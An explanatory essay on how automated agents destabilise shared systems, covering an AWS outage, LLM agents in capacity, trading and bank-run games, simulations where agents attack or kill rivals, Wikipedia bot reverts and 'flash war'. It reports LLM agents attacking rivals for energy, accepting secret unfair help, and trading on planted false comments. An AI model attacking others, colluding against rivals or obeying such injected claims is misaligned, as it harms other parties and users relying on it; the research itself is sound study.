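That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had already installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The second Enactor was deleting outdated plans at the time, and it deleted the one the slow Enactor had just installed. This left DynamoDB's address blank and the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from repairing it.

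This is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes acts first. Each Enactor followed its rules, and the clean-up would have been harmless if it had run a moment earlier. Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses a little over two and a half hours after the failure.

Repairing the address did not end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its contact with each one every few minutes, and those contacts lapsed during the failure. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. The queue grew so long that attempts expired before they finished and had to be queued again, much as duplicate packets had clogged the internet in 1986. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 they began limiting new work and restarting machines to empty the queues, and the contacts were back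 about an hour and a quarter later.

A third loop followed in the equipment that spreads traffic across servers. New servers came into service before they had received their network settings, so they failed automatic health checks, dropped out, passed the next check and returned. This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed more checks. Another safeguard responded to the delays by taking working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by turning that safeguard off.

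AWS switched off the planning program and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity the traffic equipment can remove when health checks fail, and to slow incoming work in one of its server systems based on queue length.

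## Do more capable AI models make a competing group more stable?

The booksellers' programs and AWS's Enactors followed fixed rules and could not recognise that they were caught in a loop. An LLM agent can look at a price of $23 million for a book about flies and conclude that something is wrong. It can also consider what other agents are likely to do. A group of capable agents might therefore share a resource more smoothly than a group of simple programs.

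More capable models may not make a competing group more stable. An agent that reasons better about its own interest may take more at the others' expense, and agents that reason alike may reach the same conclusion at the same moment. In early tests with simulated games, more capable models have made groups more stable in some games and less stable in others. The rules of the game and the information the agents share have usually mattered more than the choice of model.

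### Larger models and a resource with too few places

Mori and Johnson ran their capacity game 43 times, with three or four LLM agents and 30 to 100 rounds per game. The agents knew the number of players and places and saw total demand in the last five to ten rounds, but they couldn't communicate. With four agents and two places, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku).

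Model size may not be the cause. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in the personalities they wrote into the prompts and in how they added randomness to the agents' choices. They also give no margins of error. Personality had a large effect. When three agents using large models competed for one place, overload ranged from 25% if the prompt called them cautious to 89% if it called them optimistic, and was 81% if it told them that patterns repeat.

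Two of the published figures also conflict, unless they describe different runs. With two places, an overload needs at least three of the four agents to ask, so an overload rate of 72.5% means the average agent joined an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 from the four-player runs with large models fell in a cluster whose agents joined an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

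Coin flips are a demanding comparison as well, because the game's payoffs push agents to ask more often than that, just as they do with three agents and one place. Suppose each of the other three agents asks with probability p. Asking wins if at most one of them asks, and staying away wins only if all three do:

- probability that asking wins: (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²
- probability that staying away wins: p³

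The two are equal when p is about 0.65. If all four agents ask at that rate, none gains by changing its own rate, and they overload the resource in 57% of rounds.

| Four agents, two places | Rounds overloaded |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Independent selfish agents in equilibrium | 57% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

The smaller models thus did about as well as independent selfish agents would, so shared reasoning isn't needed to explain their result. Only the larger models did worse. The payoffs also give agents no reason to relieve an overload. If three agents ask and one backs out, demand falls to two, which makes staying away the losing choice, so the agent that backed out still loses its point. On a real network, backing out would at least spare it a wasted attempt.

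### Seven small models and an added grouping rule

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used much smaller models in a similar game. Seven agents ran versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone or in a car without a connection. Each model received recent demand as a string of digits and predicted the next one. A separate program used the prediction to estimate how likely demand was to fit within capacity, adjusted the estimate by the agent's tendency to follow or oppose its model, and then flipped a weighted coin to choose the agent's action.

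Johnson compared five levels of what the paper calls sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents adapt | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical (calculated as coin flips) | No | No |
| 2 | Identical (calculated) | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

With three places or fewer, coin flips caused the fewest overloads and the adapting identical agents caused the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and with five or more they had almost no overloads. The order reversed when there were places for about half the agents, as it also did in groups of 11 and 15.

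No level used a larger model, so the experiment provides little evidence about intelligence in the ordinary sense. Agents adapted through small changes in their tendency to follow their models, but the models themselves never learned. Johnson added code that formed the groups by tracking each agent's loyalty and moving the agent to a group with similar tendencies. Johnson leaves open whether real agents would form such groups by themselves.

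The grouping rule usually produced two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which limited how many agents would try to use the resource at once. If each group acts as a block, the variance of demand grows with the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents move together. Among 15 agents, adding groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there were places for 40% of them, but raised it by 8.9 points when there were places for 67%.

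When capacity is plentiful, the good results come partly from agents leaving some of it unused. With five places for seven agents, coin flips set to produce an average demand of five overload the resource in 36% of rounds. The grouped agents asked for only three or four places on average. Similarly, Johnson reports that with a single place, some agents won 84% of rounds although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. An agent that asked for the place could win only in the other 8.5%, so these agents earned nearly all their wins by staying away.

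### Rules that reward or prevent overuse

The agents in these games could only request the resource or stay away. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which agents also choose how much to request. Five agents, which produce images, text, video, code and speech, share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power in each of five rounds. Each may request between 2 and 8 units, so five requests of 4 would use the full supply. If the total exceeds 20, the server cuts everyone's allocation, and the cut grows with the square of the excess demand or of a similar measure.

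Such a rule can penalize the group heavily and the agent that caused the trouble very little. Suppose the server multiplies each request by the square of the ratio of capacity to total demand. If one agent requests 8 while the others request 4, it receives 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6, and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2, half of what they would have had by requesting 4. But each agent still gets more by requesting 8 than by requesting 4, whatever the others do, and an agent that calculates better only finds this out sooner.

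Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that stronger models respond more to such incentives. In a simulated warehouse, one agent fetched items and a faster one packed them. The packer lost points whenever it had to wait. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash took over some of the fetching in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini kept to its role in all ten and lost points. Taking over the fetching made sense here, but the same flexibility would be harmful wherever the rules reward taking too much. In related experiments, instructions to be fair often failed when unfair behaviour was still rewarded and nothing in the environment stopped it.

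Some rules make overload impossible. Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, place LLM agents in an auction called the Kelly mechanism, which divides the full capacity among agents in proportion to their bids. If one agent bids 6 and another bids 4 for 100 units, they receive 60 and 40. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that, under this rule, selfish bidding in equilibrium still achieves at least three quarters of the value of the best possible division.

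GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), tested whether LLM agents could sustain a shared resource that regrows, such as a fish stock. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) reviews this and later work and reports that cooperation varied with the model, its partners, the prompt and the way the agents interacted. In CoopEval, a later comparison, contracts and mediators helped most among capable models. Capability may therefore be more useful when agents can make binding deals.

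### Why more agents may not cancel out errors

Agents that all act together do harm in a capacity game, but in a market they can help if they all push the price towards what the asset is worth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each trade into a response to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. The remainder, such as a reaction to a recent trend, can be called the error, although the agent may have good reasons for it.

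Suppose each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their sum contains N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the earlier formula for total demand, applied to an average. The first term shrinks as agents join, but the second doesn't depend on N, so the variance can't fall below it. The table gives the variance of the average error when σ² is 1.

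| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.501 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million agents is about as unreliable as the average of two independent ones.

### Do better models make more similar errors?

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the price gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed each model's response to the price gap, and compared the remaining errors for all 21 pairs of models. The errors were more strongly correlated in pairs with higher scores on general tests. Scores and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47.5% of the variation in these correlations using one test, and 58% using another. Coming from the same company made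 no significant difference, so a market whose firms buy from several AI companies may have less variety than it appears to.

Across the models, the floor was 0.010, about half of a single model's error variance of 0.021. The evidence that the floor rises with capability is weaker than the evidence on correlation. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test can overstate the certainty of the pattern.

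Correlation can also rise without raising the floor. Suppose two models share an error with variance 0.01, and each adds independent noise with variance 0.03. If better training cuts the noise variance to 0.01, the models become more reliable and the floor stays at 0.01, but the correlation doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 because the shared error now makes up half of each model's error variance. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability may change both ρ and σ², but they tested only how it relates to ρ.

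Agents can behave in correlated ways for reasons unrelated to their models. In the simulated market that Ross and colleagues built, all the traders started with the same amounts of cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other at about the same time. Mixing models wouldn't have prevented that, but giving the traders different starting holdings might have.

### LLM traders with accurate and false information

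The simulated market had one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. LLM traders saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value and traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. All the LLM traders in a run used the same model. The larger their share of the market, the more closely the price followed the true value.

Of the three models Ross and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on general tests made larger pricing errors when only LLM agents traded. The average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given price gap, and Sonnet traded the most cautiously.

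Larger orders help only up to a point. If the average trader buys λ shares for each unit of the gap, and the price moves by δ for each share of the average order, then

next gap = gap × (1 − δλ)

At δλ = 1, the traders correct the price in one round. When δλ is above 2, they overshoot by more each time, as the routing agents did. δ is higher in a market with fewer orders waiting, and Gemini's traders would be the first to become unstable.

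Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments per round falsely claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The pricing error now grew with the share of LLM traders, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. With harmless comments, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, so the most capable model was wrong most often. Adding more agents couldn't average the error away, because they had all read the same comments.

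The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment may have tested their obedience more than their judgement. The agents had no way to check the claim, whereas a real trader could look at a company's accounts or stop trading. Even with harmless comments, volatility rose as LLM agents replaced random traders.

### Less herding than human professionals

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that LLM agents herded less than people. They used LLM agents to repeat a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier trades and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Traders herded when they ignored the hint to follow the crowd.

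In one version of the study, the price fully reflected earlier trades. After two purchases, for example, the price was 84.5, but a trader with an unfavorable hint should have valued the asset at 70 and sold. The four LLMs followed their hints in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, where the price adjusted too slowly, the LLMs followed their hints in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

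The models avoided herding partly by mistake. When the price adjusts slowly, a trader can sometimes earn more by copying the crowd. The LLMs were in this situation in over a third of their decisions, but they never copied. Their explanations show that they usually valued the asset at 70 or 30 based on their own hint alone, as if earlier trades contained no information. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because it thought the asset was worth 30, although four of the five earlier trades had been sales.

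After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was the better choice, the models copied in 47% of decisions in the slow version. Their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore cause them to herd again.

Newer models can also avoid errors that older ones make. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the reverse of the usual convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as it had with the usual colors.

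These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues, because traders can sell together without copying one another if they have seen the same news and interpret it the same way. Hansen and Lee gave their traders private hints that could differ, whereas the traders in the false-information test all read the same comments.

### When investors run for the exit

A run starts when investors withdraw because they expect others to. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a fund that has to sell investments at a loss to repay anyone who leaves early. Thirty of its 50 investors decide at the same time whether to leave. Leaving returns 1. In one case, staying returns 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 leave, and 0.79 if the other 29 leave. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both Nash equilibria.

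Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investors deciding whether to leave a fund. One kind used DeepSeek R1, an LLM, and the other used Q-learning, a much simpler method that learns by trial and error which action earns the most. After 500,000 rounds of practice, the Q-learning investors all left when the fund's investments were weaker than a certain level and otherwise stayed. Thirty copies of DeepSeek R1 split between leaving and staying, even though they had identical instructions. They calculated the break-even point correctly but made different assumptions about what the others would do, which made the outcome harder to predict.

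DeepSeek R1 did better than the Q-learners when the fund might default. In this version, the average return stayed the same, but investors who remained sometimes got nothing. The Q-learners became too cautious after a few losses and left even when staying paid more on average. DeepSeek R1 calculated the average return and behaved almost as before.

Giving each LLM investor a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength also made the group more predictable, because it led them all to infer that others would leave below some threshold. Their withdrawals then closely followed the theory. The study tested only one LLM, so other models may behave differently.

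Fu and colleagues tested seven leading models in a simulation called FRAIL. In one game, 15 depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. In another, eight lenders decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower as their loans came due. Both the bank and the borrower would have survived if enough agents had waited. The agents had no way to communicate or make agreements, and 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed. In a crowdfunding game that refunded pledges if the project didn't start, the project failed in only 23% of runs.

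Fu and colleagues then let the agents make promises that the simulation enforced. Depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw, and lenders could sign an agreement to wait. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded for each model.

| Model | Bank, no agreement | Bank, coalition | Borrower, no agreement | Borrower, signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-sol | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
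| GPT-terra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| GLM | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

A model's success in one kind of run doesn't predict its success in another. DeepSeek, for example, saved every bank but lost every borrower. Coalitions reduced bank failures from 77% to 26%, but had almost no effect on the two GPT models.

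Early promises seemed to matter most. When agents had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed no more than 10%. Part of that difference may be because agents already inclined to stay made promises earlier. Paid commitments worked less well than free ones, since the promised payments added to what the bank owed.

The way the agents reported their decisions may have caused some of the runs. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to pick the action at random. A depositor that gives 5% in every round has only a 54% chance of staying through all twelve. An agent with slight doubts might have stayed if it had to choose outright, but under this method it could end up withdrawing, which would weaken the bank and alarm the other depositors.

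### Every game waited for its players

These groups were small, with at most 30 LLM agents deciding at once and often only three or four. The players mostly had similar stakes, whereas a real market might have one very large trader whose sale matters more than those of a thousand small ones. In the financial games, every agent in a run usually used the same model. Some of the models were old, especially GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, though the 2026 studies of trading and bank runs found fragile groups with much newer ones.

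None of the experiments tested speed. The simulations waited for every agent's decision before moving on, so an agent lost nothing by thinking longer. In a live contest, an AI model that reasons for longer acts on older information, and in the routing model, older information means that weaker reactions are enough to make a group unstable. Faster AI models might therefore make a group more stable even if they reason less well, unless their speed leads them to react more often than new information arrives.

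Researchers could test this by changing the bank game so that the bank pays withdrawals in order of arrival while other agents are still thinking. Careful depositors might then find that the cash was gone, and their owners would have a reason to give them less time to think.

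## When do agents stop competing and start attacking their rivals?

The depositors in the bank game could hurt one another only by withdrawing their own money. Some agents can also disable a rival directly, for example by jamming its connection or ending its program on a shared server. An attack takes time the agent could have spent gathering the resource, so it doesn't always benefit the attacker.

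### When an attack pays

Suppose that two agents collect apples that keep growing back. An agent gathers g apples per time step while its rival is active and G while the rival is disabled. An attack takes a steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and disables the rival for T steps. It pays if

(G − g) × T > g × a

The left side is the extra gain while the rival is out, and the right side is what the attacker gives up. In the game used in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), two hits from a beam remove a rival for 20 steps. Suppose one agent can collect at most 10 apples in that time, and two active agents share them equally.

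| Apples that grow in 20 steps | Each agent's share | One agent alone | Extra from removing the rival | An attack pays if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 steps |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 steps |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 5 steps |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | never pays |

With 20 apples, both agents collect as fast as they can, so neither gains by removing the other. With 10 or fewer, the attacker can take everything the rival would have had. The limit stays at 20 steps as apples become scarcer, because what the attacker gains and what it loses by attacking shrink together. In practice the attacker loses even less, since an agent waiting for an apple to grow loses nothing by firing.

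Agents have more reason to attack when they can attack or gather faster. With 16 apples, an attacker gains apples if the attack takes 4 steps but loses some if it takes 10. Faster gathering makes a plentiful resource worth fighting over. If each agent could collect 20 apples in 20 steps, the 20 apples in the last row would no longer be enough for both, and an attacker would gain apples from any attack shorter than 20 steps.

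Thinking about a rival can also use up an agent's limited resources. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulated world of LLM agents, an agent stops operating once it has used up its allowance of generated text, so deliberating about a rival makes it stop sooner.

The condition leaves out how other agents respond. A rival may return and retaliate, which makes attacking less attractive. But an agent that expects to be attacked has an extra reason to attack first, because it would gather nothing while disabled.

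### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents would learn to attack without being told to. In their game Gathering, each of two agents earned a point for each apple it collected and nothing for hitting the other. Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings.

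The agents fired more when apples took longer to grow back and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, the agents didn't learn to attack. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, because the benefit of a hit comes only later, when the agent collects apples in the rival's absence. Training on a larger store of past experience reduced attacks, apparently because it helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim.

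Larger networks made the agents in Gathering more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues found the opposite in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, each wolf nearby earns a reward, which is greater if both are there. Wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often.

The payoffs don't explain this difference. To estimate them, Leibo and colleagues matched agents trained in peaceful settings against agents trained in aggressive ones and averaged the scores. Both games had the same payoff structure as the two trading firms, in which each side gains by making a choice that leaves both worse off when both make it.

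The two games differed in which behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler, because hunting together requires the wolves to find each other or wait. The larger networks could learn the harder behaviour, so greater ability led to more aggression in Gathering and more cooperation in Wolfpack.

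### LLM agents that can kill for energy

In the simulation that Masumori and Ikegami (2025) describe in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, an LLM agent attacks by naming its target and the program carries out the attack, so the agent may not need to learn to aim. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gains 50 from each food source, and dies when it runs out of energy. Agents can also share energy, reproduce and send messages.

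In populations of up to 60 agents with food available, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini did not. Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The table shows the share of trials with an attack, first under the standard prompt and then with the added sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

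| Model | Standard prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

With no food to gather, an agent loses nothing by attacking, and taking the victim's energy would roughly double the attacker's remaining time. An agent that acted only to prolong its own survival would therefore always attack. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. The comparison with the well-fed populations doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because group size and run length also changed.

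All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per setting. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials under one prompt and in one under the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, so even the most striking result is uncertain.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have a survival instinct because the prompt didn't give them the goal of staying alive. But the prompt described how the agents would die and included the option to "attack and kill" others for energy. Replacing that phrase with milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests, but the option remained, and agents in the two-agent test had few others. The models may simply have continued the kind of story the prompt suggested.

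Another of their experiments is also evidence against a single instinct behind both attacking rivals and avoiding death. They told agents to fetch a treasure from behind a strip of deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half its trials, went into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, refused in two thirds of trials.

### Sabotage in newer simulations

Many experiments with newer models also push the models towards conflict. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a prompt that presented fighting over resources as normal, then tested them in scenarios that included ending a rival's process on a shared server. Such tests can show that a model will attack a rival when prompted, but not how often it would do so unprompted.

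Agents also seem to attack more when they can see how strong their rivals are. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 agents running GPT-5 mini in a game where each could build industry or military strength and raid a neighbour. An attacker with 8 military units against a defender's 3 loses 3 units and can seize up to 5 units of industry. An agent can't work this out without seeing its neighbour's strength. When the agents could see their neighbours' holdings, the number of attacks almost tripled. However, those runs also lasted longer, which left more time for attacks, and each combination of settings had only one run.

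When agents could announce whom they would attack next, the average number of attacks per run rose slightly, from 303 to 334, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. Fewer runs ended with the shared environment exhausted, though, so counting attacks alone would miss part of the effect.

In Emergence World, a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI, agents could punch, steal and commit arson, and nothing enforced the town's rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises the first results, from a single run of each model. All ten agents running Grok 4.1 Fast were dead within four days, after extreme violence. The ten running GPT-5 mini also died, but with little violence. The ten running Gemini 3 Flash all survived, despite serious conflict.

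Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and filled it with Grok agents. In one of their studies, a single agent whose prompt incited it to crime committed 86–100% of the crimes in each run. Punishment didn't change its behaviour, and it typically committed another crime one hour of game time after being punished. Software that refused harmful actions before they took effect did prevent them, although the researchers were testing their own system. Violence in a group may therefore be due more to one agent's instructions than to the model that all the agents share.

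Instructions can also change whom an agent regards as a rival. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes an agent prompted to care about its own survival and reproduction. Food was scarce, and the agent judged another agent of the same selfish type to be its most dangerous competitor. It attacked that agent repeatedly, although the victim never fought back. A coalition of agents with more cooperative prompts later eliminated the attacker, which by then had no possible ally. Under the simple condition, the early attacks would have counted as a success if they had freed enough food.

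The threat of retaliation deters an attack only if there is a later round. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), every war game ended in war when the models were told which round would be the last.

A model that refrains from violence may still accept other unfair advantages. GPT-4.1 never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's test. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), it accepted secret help against its rivals in a competitive game, while Claude 4.5 refused. Both models acknowledged about nine times in ten that the help was unfair, so recognising unfairness didn't determine what they did.

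### Fewer attacks among dying agents

The number of attacks can fall simply because fewer agents are alive to make them. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a survival game and varied how much food each needed per turn. The harshest run had 19 attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two easiest, which seems to contradict the idea that scarcity causes aggression.

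But the harshest run lasted 20 turns instead of 60, and its agents took 201 actions, compared with 648 in an easy run. Attacks made up about 9% of actions in the harsh run and 12–13% in the easy one. Measuring attacks as a share of actions removes most of their apparent decline, but the remaining difference still doesn't support the idea that hunger made these agents more violent.

Pasichnyk also ran a version in which food needs were low and agents competed for mates, and no attacks occurred. This was a single run on a smaller grid with different rules, so what the agents competed for may not explain the lack of attacks.

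### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Field data raise a further problem, because one agent can undo another's work without any conflict between them. Wikipedia's bots are programs that do routine editing, such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over that period, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with 3 times for human editors reverting other humans. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years.

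Tsvetkova and colleagues interpreted these reverts as disagreement, though they noted that bots edit far more than people and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They traced most of the activity to bots that maintained links between language editions, and suggested that differing naming rules caused it.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes a case in which one bot reverted another even though both were running the same code for the same purpose. An editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces around the dash, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old link so that it led straight to the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the link again. That edit counts as a revert because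 it restored the earlier version of the page, but both bots were only following the editors' changes to the title.

Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on Wikipedia articles in seven languages up to 2016. Half came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9% of cases the bot that made that edit never reverted back on that page. About 96% of the reverts were maintenance of links and redirects. They estimate that genuine conflict made up about 0.5%, and at most 4%.

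The two studies also counted returned reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles and found that bots returned each other's reverts more than people did. Two maintenance bots that tidy up after each other on different pages would look like opponents by that measure, but not by Geiger and Halfaker's, which counts page by page. The studies also covered different periods and languages, so the 0.5% isn't a direct correction of the earlier study. Still, Geiger and Halfaker's interpretation is more convincing because they read samples of the edits and traced why the bots had made them.

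Some Wikipedia bots did get into real fights. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten, and the pair reversed each other 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT kept repairing. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single page. Neither bot was programmed to disable the other, and their developers agreed about what the references should contain.

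Counting reverts would overstate conflict on Wikipedia, but relying on the bots' own edit summaries could miss it. CyberBot II automatically described its edits as rescuing references even while it was damaging them.

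## Does machine speed make military crises escalate?

A country that expects to be attacked may do better by attacking first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His example is a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he guesses what the householder is thinking.

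Fast weapons could make this worse by leaving both sides less time to discover that they are mistaken.

### How less time makes a first strike more tempting

Suppose a country loses 40 in a war if it strikes first, 100 if its rival takes it by surprise, and 50 if it waits but confirms an attack in time to protect its forces. It loses nothing if there is peace.

With plenty of time to check, the country confirms nine real attacks in ten, so it loses 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 on average when attacked. If it puts the chance of an attack at p, it expects to lose 55p by waiting and 40 by striking, so striking is better only when p is above 40/55, or 73%. With little time, it confirms only one real attack in ten and loses 95 on average when attacked, so striking is better when p is above 40/95, or 42%.

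| Cost of a war the country starts | Suspicion needed to strike, with plenty of time | With little time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73% | 42% |
| 20 | 36% | 21% |

A larger first-strike advantage, shown in the second row, also lowers the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fast autonomous weapons could create such an advantage, because they might destroy a country's command systems and even its nuclear weapons before it can retaliate.

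Suppose both countries are peaceful, but neither is sure about the other. Each has its own estimate of the chance that its rival is determined to attack, and all estimates from 0 to 50% are equally likely. If the threshold for striking is 73%, neither country strikes. If it is 42%, each country strikes when its estimate is above 42%, which happens 16% of the time.

Its rival can work this out too. If a country thinks there is a 35% chance that its rival is determined to attack, it must add the chance that a peaceful rival would attack out of fear. That brings the total to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.16, or about 45%, which is above the threshold. So this country attacks too, which gives its rival more reason to fear an attack.

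| Round of reasoning | A peaceful country strikes if its estimate is above | Chance that a peaceful country strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 7% | 85% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Having less time has led two peaceful countries to attack each other. A threshold of 36% starts the same spiral, so a large enough first-strike advantage can lead them to attack even when they have plenty of time.

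Real leaders may not follow the reasoning this far, and they can talk to each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the Cold War's smaller conflicts did not become a war between the superpowers partly because the superpowers communicated and decisions took hours.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

Schelling described leaders who decide to strike, but a war might also start without such a decision. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, described a "flash war", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides react to each other so quickly that fighting begins or spreads before people can stop it. Scharre based the idea on the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated selling triggered more automated selling within minutes.

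The analogy is strong in one respect. Each side's rules can look sensible alone and still form a runaway loop together, as the two booksellers' pricing programs did. Armies are even less able than booksellers to find such a loop in advance, because they keep their systems secret and can't test them against the enemy's.

War also lacks two safeguards that markets have. An exchange can halt everyone's trading at once, but no authority can halt the weapons of two hostile countries, and a country that pauses its own weapons is exposed if its rival doesn't do the same. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the 2010 crash with thousands made at absurd prices, but nobody can reverse a missile strike.

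Most military action is much slower than trading. A ship can take days to arrive, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour. Forces also run out of ammunition. These limits give people time to intervene, although they may have little left to decide if a program has already launched a missile.

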